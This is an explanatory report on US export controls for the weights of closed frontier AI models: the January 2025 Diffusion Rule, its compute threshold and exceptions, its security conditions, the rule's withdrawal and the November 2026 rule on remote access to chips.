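# Export Controls on the Weights of Closed Frontier AI Models

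## What are closed model weights, and what is an export control?

An export control on model weights is a rule that requires a developer to get its government's permission before sending a copy of an AI model abroad or giving one to certain foreigners at home. The United States adopted such a rule for the most powerful closed models in January 2025 and formally removed it in November 2026. In June 2026 it also used older powers to restrict foreign access to two models already in service, and in October 2026 China proposed a control of its own. The American measures rest on trade law developed for physical goods and technical know-how, and much of the dispute about them is over how well that law fits a large file of numbers.

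### Weights, copies and hosted access

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of text and other data through a network of simple calculations and gradually adjusting the network's numbers until its outputs are close to the ones the developer wants. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes them as the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy of the model. Running a copy also requires the model's code, but the code is a smaller part of the developer's achievement than the weights. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

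Whoever holds the weights can copy them at almost no cost, run them on any suitable hardware, and retrain them to remove the refusals the developer built in, and nobody can recall the copy. A customer with hosted access sends prompts to the provider's servers, where the model runs, and receives only the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the customer never sees the weights, the model's architecture or its source code. The provider can also log the exchange, filter it or close the account. Another developer can still reproduce some of the model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers.

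Outsiders can use a closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude models, only through the developer or its partners. With an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama series, anyone may download the weights. Closed weights can still be held in several places and countries. To serve European customers from a data center in Ireland, a developer has to put a copy of the weights there, which is an export in the ordinary sense of trade law.

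Regulators who want to control only the most capable models need some way of picking them out, and they have commonly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The US threshold in 2025 was 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb for the amount is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens of training data),

where a token is a word or piece of a word. A model with 500 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens of training data comes to 9 × 10^25, just under the line. On 30,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^26 takes a little over three months.

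Compute appeals to regulators because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and because developers can calculate it before training starts. Tests for dangerous abilities need a model to test, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. But compute is a rough proxy for capability. Better training methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations each year, and distillation weakens the link further, so a fixed threshold gradually stops matching the level of danger it was meant to mark.

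### How a US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the Commerce Department's primary authority over exports of "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Other agencies run separate systems, such as the State Department, which licenses weapons exports, and the Treasury, which administers financial sanctions.

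Export controls are easiest to follow with a simple product. BIS's *Introduction to Commerce Department Export Controls*, a beginner's guide from 2010, uses the polygraph, or lie detector, as its example. Suppose a company in Ohio makes polygraphs for police forces and wants to sell some abroad.

A company must first establish whether the item is "subject to the EAR". Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is now, and some foreign-made goods. They exclude published information and software, including anything posted on a public website with no restriction on sharing it further. For example, the EAR don't cover a polygraph handbook on sale to anyone, but they do cover the manufacturer's confidential design drawings. The exclusion has exceptions, including some encryption software and computer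 files for making guns, but it helps explain why controls on weights mainly concern closed models. An item can be subject to the EAR and still not need a license.

Next the company looks for its product on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN, in which the first digit gives one of ten categories and the letter one of five product groups. The polygraph's ECCN is 3A981, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text of the list, also has an entry, 3E980, for the technology needed to develop, produce or use polygraphs. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license. When BIS added model weights to the list in 2025, it numbered the entry 4E091, which puts them under computers (4) and groups them with technology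 (E), such as blueprints and know-how, rather than software (D).

Each entry also lists one or more reasons for control. The polygraph's reason is crime control, which the company looks up in a table of countries. In the example in BIS's guide, a sale to Honduras needs a license but a sale to Iceland does not. Whether a license is needed can also depend on the buyer and the purpose. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations subject to special license requirements, and the EAR restrict some uses, such as work on nuclear weapons, whatever the item is.

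When an export requires a license, the company may be able to use a license exception, which is a standing permission for a class of transactions. One exception covers low-value shipments, such as certain firearm parts worth up to $500. The polygraph entry does not allow this exception, so the company applies to BIS for a license. BIS examines the item, the destination, the use and the reliability of everyone involved, and often also sends the application to the Departments of State, Energy or Defense.

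BIS judges each license application under the review policy for that kind of item. BIS's *Crime control and detection* sets a generally favorable, case-by-case policy for polygraphs, unless there is civil disorder in the country or region or a risk that the buyer will use the machines to abuse human rights. Some applications face a "presumption of denial," which means that BIS starts from refusal, as it does for firearms going to non-government buyers in certain countries. Two products that need a license for the same country can therefore have very different chances of approval.

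### Which movements count

Under the EAR, an export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including by email, by upload or in a suitcase. Gifts count, and so do transfers to the company's own foreign subsidiary. If a dealer in Iceland sends one of the Ohio polygraphs on to Honduras, that is a reexport, and it needs a license just as a direct sale would. If the Honduran police then pass the machine to a private security firm in the same country, that is an in-country transfer. The crime-control provision requires licenses only for exports and reexports. The entry for advanced AI computers also requires them for in-country transfers, because it applies to shipments "to or within" the destinations it covers.

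A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Suppose the company hires a Honduran engineer on a work visa and shows her the confidential drawings in Ohio. Under the EAR, this is an export to Honduras, and the company needs a license for it. The rule uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so if she had since become a citizen of Iceland, the release would be an export to Iceland. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens and lawful permanent residents, who are not foreign persons. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits can all be releases. Looking at a finished polygraph is not a release unless the inspection reveals the controlled technology. The rule covers source code, the instructions that programmers write, but not object code, the machine-readable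 version that a computer runs.

The EAR also apply to some goods made abroad. A foreign-made polygraph is subject to the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to a country such as Iran or Cuba. Under the foreign direct product rule, a polygraph can be subject to the EAR even if it contains no US parts. For example, if a factory in Malaysia builds polygraphs from US drawings in entry 3E980 and knowingly sells them to Iran, the machines are subject to the EAR even though they have never been in the United States. This is because they are the direct product of listed US technology and are going to a destination the rule names. The rule would not cover the same machine if it were sold to a Malaysian police force.

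The United States has several foreign direct product rules, each with its own list of technologies and destinations. Some also cover items made in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of US technology. The United States uses such a rule to control advanced AI chips made in foreign factories.

### Country groups and is-informed letters

Besides the table that settles the Honduras and Iceland cases, the EAR sort countries into lettered groups, which determine, among other things, which exceptions are available and how far some foreign direct product rules reach. Group A contains members of international export control arrangements and close partners. Group D contains countries of concern, in numbered columns: D:1 for national security, D:2 for nuclear matters, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missiles, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Country Groups*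 includes Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Venezuela in D:5, but the State Department's list of embargoed countries prevails if the two differ. China is also in D:5, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

Export restrictions tied to a country group can also apply to companies operating outside that group. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that its license requirement for advanced chips covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in D:5 countries, even when those subsidiaries operate elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement therefore still applies to advanced chips for a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia.

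The rules above are all public and general, but BIS can also privately tell a single company, in an is-informed letter, that it now needs a license for the transactions the letter describes. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a regulation. If BIS learned that the Icelandic dealer was passing polygraphs to Russian military intelligence, it could write to the Ohio company and require a license for any further sale to that dealer, without telling the company's competitors. Just Security reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often as a first step towards a public rule. The letters let officials act quickly when they think a shipment is about to leave, but outsiders cannot check the reasons for them. This became contentious when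 BIS sent such a letter about two AI models already in use in June 2026.

### Why confine weights, and what else a state can control

Officials who want to restrict access to frontier weights give reasons that were familiar in export control long before AI. A capable model might help people without expert training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It might find and exploit software flaws for cyberattacks. A rival state's armed forces or intelligence services might use it for planning, analysis and weapons development. The argument for controlling the weights in particular is that the operator of a hosted model can refuse requests, monitor use and cut off users, but permanently loses these protections once a hostile government has the file. These arguments assume that the model adds to what the adversary can already do, which has to be shown for each model.

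Weights are only one of the things a state can control. It can also control chips, the hardware that trains and runs models. Few companies can make chips, customs officers can count them, and a shortage slows both a rival's own training and its use of anyone else's model. A control on weights covers a finished product, so it does not prevent a rival from training its own model. Weights are also hard to contain, because a thief could carry them out on a drive or send them over a network.

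Hosted access is harder to classify. Suppose the Ohio company stops selling polygraphs to Honduras. Instead, the Honduran police send it recordings of a suspect's pulse and breathing, and an examiner in Ohio analyzes them and sends back a verdict. No machine or drawing leaves the country. Rozenshtein writes that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign customers who use American software in this way. A control on the weights of a hosted model would not affect its ordinary foreign users, since the weights never leave the developer's servers. It would instead apply, through the deemed-export rule, to the developer's employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, some of whom may be the researchers best able to fix the model's faults.

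## What did the January 2025 rule control, and who could receive the weights?

The Diffusion Rule controlled copies of the weights but not hosted access to the models. It required a license to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to any country, though it waived this requirement for companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories if they kept the weights in secure facilities. BIS would review applications from anyone else with a presumption of denial.

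BIS published the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on January 15, 2025. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it and until January 15, 2026 to meet the security conditions for stored weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, so this section mostly describes what exporters would have had to do. But the text stayed in the regulations, and eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still showed the waiver for allied companies in August 2026.

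BIS explains in the preamble that it singled out the weights because a model's architecture and supporting code produce meaningless output without them. The architecture and code are often public, or a competitor can reverse-engineer them, but training new frontier weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months, so a rival with neither the weights nor the chips gains little from having the rest.

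### The threshold and how to count towards it

Entry 4E091 covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". The entry's technical notes define parameters as any values that a model learns in training, which are the weights and some smaller sets of numbers such as biases. Operations are the mathematical operations of the main training run and all later training, including fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. Operations used to collect and select the data do not count.

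BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because controlling weights trained with less compute would have achieved little. Such weights were already stored around the world, and foreign developers had models of that kind too. Technical experts across the government expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS called compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

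The notes also show where the 6 in the usual rule of thumb comes from. When a token passes forward through the network, the computer multiplies a value by each weight and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. The backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust the weights, takes another four. A model with N weights therefore needs about 6N operations for each token, and training it on D tokens takes

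C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations. For a model with 400 billion weights and 42 trillion tokens of training data,

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26,

which is just over the line. With 41 trillion tokens the same model comes to 9.84 × 10^25 and stays under it. But if the developer then spends another 2 × 10^24 operations on fine-tuning, the total rises to 1.004 × 10^26 and the entry covers the model after all. A developer close to the line has to keep counting after the main run ends.

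Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which the network contains many sub-networks and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. Entry 4E091 does not mention such designs, but it counts the operations that training requires, not the weights in the finished file, so N should be the number of active weights, those that process a given token. Suppose a model has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 400 billion are active for any one token. Training it on 42 trillion tokens takes about 1.0 × 10^26 operations, the same as before. Using all 1.6 trillion weights in the formula would give 4.0 × 10^26, four times the actual number.

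Developers could have used distillation to keep a model under the compute threshold, by training a large model once and having it write the training data for a smaller one. The rule's notes therefore counted some of the larger model's compute toward the smaller model's total. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If that other model's weights were closed, the developer also had to add the operations spent on training it.

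Suppose a lab had trained a new model with 6 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text generated by its older closed model, which took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The total would have been 1.1 × 10^26 even before adding the compute used to generate the text, so the new model would have needed a license. If an open model had generated the text, the lab would have added only the compute for generation, which is small because it needs no backward pass. If several closed models supplied data, the lab had to count the training compute of only the largest, and it never had to count the same operations twice. The provision would have been hard to apply to a developer that trained on the outputs of a competitor's model, because the developer would seldom know how much compute the competitor had used.

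### Open models and the moving line

The entry did not apply to open weights, in keeping with the EAR's general exclusion for published information. A developer could therefore post its weights online without permission, but needed permission to share them privately with a foreign company. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It cited independent researchers who study model safety and small companies that build on open models, for example in translation. It also considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, and knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

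Companies often train an open model further on their own data and keep the result to themselves. The entry also excluded these derived models, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a benchmark figure explained below, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives 2 × 10^25, but the entry is the operative text.) Suppose a company starts with an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. If it adds 2 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the entry's threshold, but the additional training is small enough to keep the exclusion, so the company needs no license. If it adds 3 × 10^25, the model loses the exclusion, and its total of 1.2 × 10^26 brings it under the entry.

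The benchmark figure belongs to another exclusion, for closed models that are no better than what anyone can already download. BIS reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert such a model. An exporter had to take the most advanced open model, as measured by a combination of widely used tests, and ask how many operations a developer would need to match it using the most efficient published training methods. Call that number M. A closed model trained with fewer than M operations was outside the entry even if it was above 10^26. Leaving aside models derived from open ones, a closed model trained with C operations therefore needed a license only if

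C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ M.

In January 2025 M was presumably below 10^26 and had no effect. If a stronger open model later raised it to 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a license, and the allowance for further training on open models would rise to 7.5 × 10^25. The entry also provided that M should not fall as training methods improved, so that exporters who had the exclusion could keep relying on it.

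BIS described this as an exclusion for "less powerful" closed models, but the entry compares models by compute rather than test scores, and a model built with less compute can be more capable. Suppose M were 3 × 10^26 operations. A lab with better secret methods might use 2 × 10^26 to build a model well ahead of the best open one, and it could export the weights freely. BIS itself said that closed developers had such methods. A less efficient developer might use 4 × 10^26 to build a worse model than the first lab's and still need a license.

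Instead of estimating M themselves, exporters could rely on any guidance from BIS, or any technical opinions published by the Department of Energy or the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models. Otherwise they could ask BIS to classify the model. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open model above the line, but the control would cover less with each open model that raised M. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic, which overstates their effect at the time.

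### Who could receive a copy

For weights covered by the entry, the rule required a license for every export, reexport and in-country transfer, to every destination. Even a copy sent to Canada needed one. BIS then removed most transactions with close allies from the requirement through a new license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, or AIA, which was the only exception available for weights. It depended on a list of places that BIS added to the regulations, here grouped by region:

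- North America: the United States and Canada
- Asia and the Pacific: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand
- Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland

The list names the United States and 18 allies and partners. It includes only 10 of the 27 members of the European Union, leaving out Poland, Austria and Portugal, among others. BIS says it chose places whose governments had taken measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI to further interests shared with the United States.

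AIA let exporters send weights without a license to a company whose ultimate parent was headquartered in a listed place. The recipient could be anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5, which include China and Russia, but it had to store the weights in a facility that met the security conditions.

For example, a US lab that had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations could keep a copy in its own data center near Frankfurt to serve European customers without applying to BIS for a license, as long as the data center met the security conditions. The entry covered the model, and sending the weights to Germany was an export even though they never left the company. But AIA applied because the lab had its headquarters in the United States and Germany was not in group D:5. The lab did not need the signed certification that the exception required from foreign buyers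 of chips. It could also put a copy in Warsaw or São Paulo on the same terms, because the exception depended on where the lab was based and excluded only Macau and group D:5 as locations.

If the lab wanted to sell a copy to a Polish telephone company that would run the model in its own data center, also near Frankfurt, it would have to apply for a license. AIA would not apply because the company's headquarters are in Poland, which is not on the list, even though the file would go to the same city. The regulation set a presumption of denial for recipients based outside the list, so the lab could expect a refusal. The Polish company could still use the model over the internet. The lab could also run the model for the company on servers that the lab owns in Poland, because the lab is based in a listed country.

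The preamble describes the review policy inconsistently. In one place, BIS applies a presumption of denial to every application for weights. In another, the presumption depends on the destination, with a presumption of approval for the listed places. Under the regulation itself, the policy depends on where the recipient is headquartered, and there is no presumption for companies based in listed places. If a US lab had wanted to store weights in China, AIA would not have covered the transfer, and the presumption of denial would have applied under the preamble but not under the regulation.

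BIS also exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in any of the 19 listed places from the deemed-export requirement, whatever their nationality. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a US lab could therefore keep working with the weights without a license. The exemption did not cover non-employees, such as visiting foreign academics, or foreign staff at the US offices of companies based outside the listed places, such as in Poland or China.

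Most of the rule concerned chips, for which BIS divided the world into what commentators call three tiers. Buyers based in the 19 listed places could get advanced chips largely without a license, while Macau and group D:5 stayed under a presumption of denial. Every other country was in the middle tier, with a cap for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS could double the cap for a country whose government gave security assurances. Data center operators in the middle tier could also apply for approved status, which gave each company a separate allowance in each country. This allowance rose from 633 million units in early 2025 to about 5.1 billion in 2027, and BIS sized it to keep the operators' clusters about a year behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. In *Public Information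 for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS notes that approved operators' chips did not count against the country's cap. Approved operators based in listed places could put no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside those places and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them, and American operators had to keep at least half in the United States. BIS set no quota for weights, since a recipient needs only one copy.

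### Security conditions for stored weights

The security conditions applied to any facility that held weights under AIA, including the US lab's data center near Frankfurt. The conditions covered buildings, networks and staff, and BIS took them from its longer guidelines for approved data centers.

The data center had to meet a standard equivalent to FedRAMP High, which the US government uses for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The core server areas could have no windows, and the data center needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. It also needed mechanisms to detect tampering and procedures to stop anyone from seizing the chips.

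The weights had to be stored on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. The operator had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, determine the rate at which each one needed to send out data for its proper purpose, and cap its output at that rate. If someone could extract the weights at the permitted rate in six months or less, the operator had to replace open access with a narrow, well-defined programming interface, such as one that only accepts prompts and returns answers.

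This last condition is stricter than it may sound. At two bytes per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so a thief could remove the whole file at

(8 × 10^11 bytes) ÷ (1.58 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 51,000 bytes per second,

which is about 51 kilobytes per second, far slower than a home internet connection. A chat service with a few hundred people reading answers at once may send out that much text. An operator could therefore serve customers through a programming interface, as providers already do, but could hardly give its engineers ordinary remote access to the machines that held the weights.

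The operator had to vet everyone with access to the data center or its systems. It had to refuse unescorted access to people on US sanctions lists, former employees of organizations on the Entity List, and anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country. People who had worked for other companies based in Macau or a D:5 country could get unescorted access only after additional checks on their continuing ties. The operator also needed a program to detect insiders who might steal the weights. These conditions applied to a lab's permanent employees even where the deemed-export exemption freed them from the license requirement.

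### Weights trained abroad

BIS also added a foreign direct product rule to control weights that had never been in the United States. Weights trained abroad were subject to the EAR if they met the description in 4E091 and had been trained on listed chips that were also subject to the EAR. The rule treated the chips as a "major component" of the plant that produced the weights. Advanced AI chips from foreign factories are subject to the EAR under a similar rule, so US jurisdiction extended from the design software and tools to the chips, and from the chips to the weights. BIS considered it impossible to train a model above the threshold without such advanced chips.

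If a French company trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in France, US export law would apply even if it gave a copy to another French company nearby. AIA would permit that transfer only if the recipient's facility met the American security conditions. To sell a copy to a customer in Poland, the developer would need a license from BIS, which would review the application with a presumption of denial. A final round of training on chips outside US jurisdiction would not remove these restrictions, because the rule also covered weights modified after the original training. The developer could still publish the weights for everyone without a license.

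### Foreign customers of US cloud providers

A foreign company can also train a model without buying chips, by renting time on a cloud provider's computers. BIS dealt with this partly by attaching conditions to chip exports. Foreign buyers who received advanced chips under AIA had to certify that, without BIS's permission, they would not rent them to companies located or headquartered outside the listed countries for training models above the threshold. Operators of approved data centers accepted a similar restriction. Neither restriction applied to running a finished model for customers.

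BIS could not attach such a condition to the use of chips inside the United States, because there was no export. Instead it added a "red flag" to its guidance for exporters. A red flag is a sign that a transaction may lead to a violation, and a company is supposed to resolve it before going ahead. This one applied to any provider that helped train a model covered by 4E091 for a company if the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the 19 listed places. BIS presumed a "substantial risk" that the customer would send the weights abroad, and warned that a provider might then have aided and abetted a violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. In the preamble, BIS applies this to the American subsidiaries of foreign companies, which might pass the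 weights on to their parents.

Suppose a Chinese company rents chips in a Virginia data center and trains a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. No chips are exported and the rule does not forbid the training, but the provider has to ask what will happen to the weights. The company needs a license to take them to Beijing. License Exception AIA is unavailable, both because the company is Chinese and because China is in country group D:5, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

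If the company replies that the weights will stay in Virginia, the provider may finish the job. The company could then offer the model over the internet, even to users in China, since the rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access. Its engineers in Beijing would need a license to download the weights, and foreign engineers in its American office would need one to work with them. The provider would have little evidence beyond the company's word that no engineer had done either without a license. The company could also publish the weights, as Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have done with their models. The entry would then no longer cover the weights, and the engineers in Beijing could download them without a license.

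## Why was the rule withdrawn, and what took its place?

The dispute that ended the Diffusion Rule was almost entirely about chips, but repealing the rule also ended its control on weights. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule. BIS repealed it on November 19, 2026, and introduced new controls that cover chips and the data centers that rent them out, but not weights.

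### The case for the rule

BIS said it wanted companies to store the weights of the most advanced US models abroad "only under stringent security conditions", as quoted by the law firm King & Spalding. In Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, defended the rule in broader terms, saying it would protect against the security risks of AI while still letting allies share in the benefits.

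The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as a compromise between control, promotion and leverage. Its designers wanted to keep the largest computing clusters and the most powerful models in the United States and a few allied countries, without restricting most commercial sales. They also wanted to use access to more chips to persuade middle-tier governments to adopt American security standards.

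Supporters of the rule outside government based their case mainly on computing power. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the new administration to keep and strengthen the rule, because more capable models need more compute and Chinese developers lacked it. It quoted the founder of DeepSeek, who had called the embargo on high-end chips his company's main constraint and thought Chinese labs might need up to four times as much compute as American ones for the same result. Anthropic argued that DeepSeek's success did not show that controls had failed, because the company had acquired a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls covered them, a point it cited from a commentary by the research institute RAND. Anthropic expected the American advantage to grow, because countries confined to older chips could face training costs ten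 times higher by 2027. Anthropic trains closed models, so the weights entry was aimed at companies like it, but its arguments were about chips and smuggling.

The think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that, if the administration weakened the rule's protections, licenses could require "know-your-customer" checks on anyone using computing power at frontier scale.

### Objections to the chip caps

Opponents first objected to how BIS had made the rule. On the day it appeared, the trade group NFTC (2025) and other associations complained to President Biden that BIS had not published a draft for comment or consulted industry. NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips in question, called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret" and said it would restrict technology already found in gaming PCs. Ken Glueck of the cloud company Oracle agreed that beating China in AI was the defining issue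 of the time, but his *America Last* (Glueck, 2025) attacked the rule as "leading from behind".

The most detailed criticism came from chip makers. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) objected that India and Luxembourg would have the same cap, and that one large cloud company could use up a country's whole allowance. Chips could also be counted more than once, because they cross several borders during manufacture and, under a companion rule, their processing power could count against a cap at each stop. In the association's hypothetical example, chips with a real capacity of 0.9 million units used 2.7 million units of allowance across the countries they passed through. The association expected customers who could not get American chips to turn to suppliers such as Huawei and Alibaba. TechNet (2025), another industry group, made the same prediction about Brazil, India, Israel and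 the Gulf states, which had the money to build up alternatives.

Governments and companies outside the favored list mostly objected to being outside it. India and Israel both complained, according to Carnegie Endowment. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a European trade association, asked BIS to treat the EU as a single entity, since dividing its members into tiers would split a single market. The Semiconductor Industry Association protested that the middle tier contained more than twenty NATO allies. (The correct number is 19, which hardly weakens the point.)

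Not every critic wanted to abolish the rule. Carnegie wanted to keep the tiers but add Israel, Switzerland and the whole EU to the favored group and give India a higher cap. It also proposed cutting the number of H100 chips that a company in the middle tier could buy each year without a license from about 1,700 to about 300. It warned that without a worldwide framework, smugglers would move to a new country each time Washington closed off an old one.

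### How little of the debate concerned weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security had 67 comments in its docket when the comment period closed. The Semiconductor Industry Association's eleven-page comment did not mention model weights, nor did Nvidia's public statement. DIGITALEUROPE mentioned them once, when describing the rule.

TechNet came closer, with a one-line request to "remove the regulatory distinction between open and closed source models". It did not say whether BIS should do this by lifting controls on closed weights or by restricting open ones, though it asked for narrower controls in the rest of its letter. TechNet also asked BIS to keep License Exception AIA, on which most permitted transfers of weights would have depended.

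A comment from the Cato Institute addressed models, arguing that American developers need users worldwide because those users generate data that improves the next model. This is a better argument against restricting hosted access than against restricting weights. Under the Diffusion Rule, a developer could still have served almost anyone over the internet and collected their data. It would have lost only the customers who insisted on running their own copy, and they might not have shared their data anyway.

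The complaints about the country list were relevant to weights, because BIS used the same list for chips and weights, but the excluded countries asked for chips. One likely reason is that the weights control would have cost most companies nothing in 2025. Few developers had a model near the threshold, open models were exempt, and an American lab could put copies in its own secure data centers in most countries. The chip caps threatened sales that were already under way. The lack of objections to the weights control and the rule's withdrawal are therefore both weak evidence about how well the control was designed.

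### An announcement without a repeal

On May 13, 2025, BIS issued a press release that called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. Accounts that date the repeal to early 2025 are wrong. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce "announced" a rescission in the web version of the release but "initiated" one in the PDF. Commerce later confirmed to GAO that it had only started the process. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS promised a replacement but didn't say when it would come or what it would contain.

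Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued on the same day. They dealt with chips used to train AI models, the diversion of chips, and China's own advanced chips. None was about the export of weights, so developers had to infer that the general instruction not to enforce the rule also covered entry 4E091.

The replacement took a year and a half. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS wrote that it would rescind "portions" of the rule's changes, which suggested that some might survive. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked BIS to keep both incentives for companies to train frontier models mostly in the United States and security requirements for data centers abroad. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a final rule to the White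 House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it on March 13 without a public explanation.

Senator Warren had asked GAO whether Commerce's press release was a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send every new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can then strike it down. Commerce argued that the press release was only a first step and told the public how officials would use their discretion. GAO disagreed on May 12, 2026. It accepted that the planned rescission was unfinished, but found that the decision not to enforce was final. That decision applied to every exporter and suspended duties that the original rule would have imposed, including the duty to get a license for weights. GAO also cited Commerce's own statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

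BIS had never sent the press release to Congress, so the Diffusion Rule was still law even though BIS had said it would not enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies with covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. If a lab had sent covered weights to a Polish company in June 2025 without a license, a later administration could in principle have brought a case until June 2030. The lab would have answered that it relied on BIS's announcement. The risk was probably small, but a cautious company could not ignore it.

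### Which chip rules survived

The pause in enforcement also caused confusion about an older rule. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to companies based in Macau or a country in group D:5, including their subsidiaries elsewhere. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule made this requirement part of a new worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters wondered whether the older one still applied.

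BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, clarified that the 2023 requirement still applied and that BIS had paused enforcement only of what the Diffusion Rule added to it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig said the pause was narrower than some companies may have assumed. BIS let legitimate data center operators keep using chips they already had.

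The guidance did not mention weights. Entry 4E091 was new in January 2025, so when BIS later set aside that month's changes, there was no earlier control on weights to return to.

### What the November 2026 rule controls

BIS finally removed the Diffusion Rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on publication on November 19. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a Commerce regulation.

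*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the rule deletes ECCN 4E091. BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule, both about chips: a license exception for sending chips abroad for development and manufacture, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

The main new control covers rented computing power. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley explains that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in another country. BIS has now narrowed that gap by requiring a license when an exporter knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million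 units of total processing performance to companies based in Macau or a group D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case.

By the measure BIS used for its 2025 country caps, an H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

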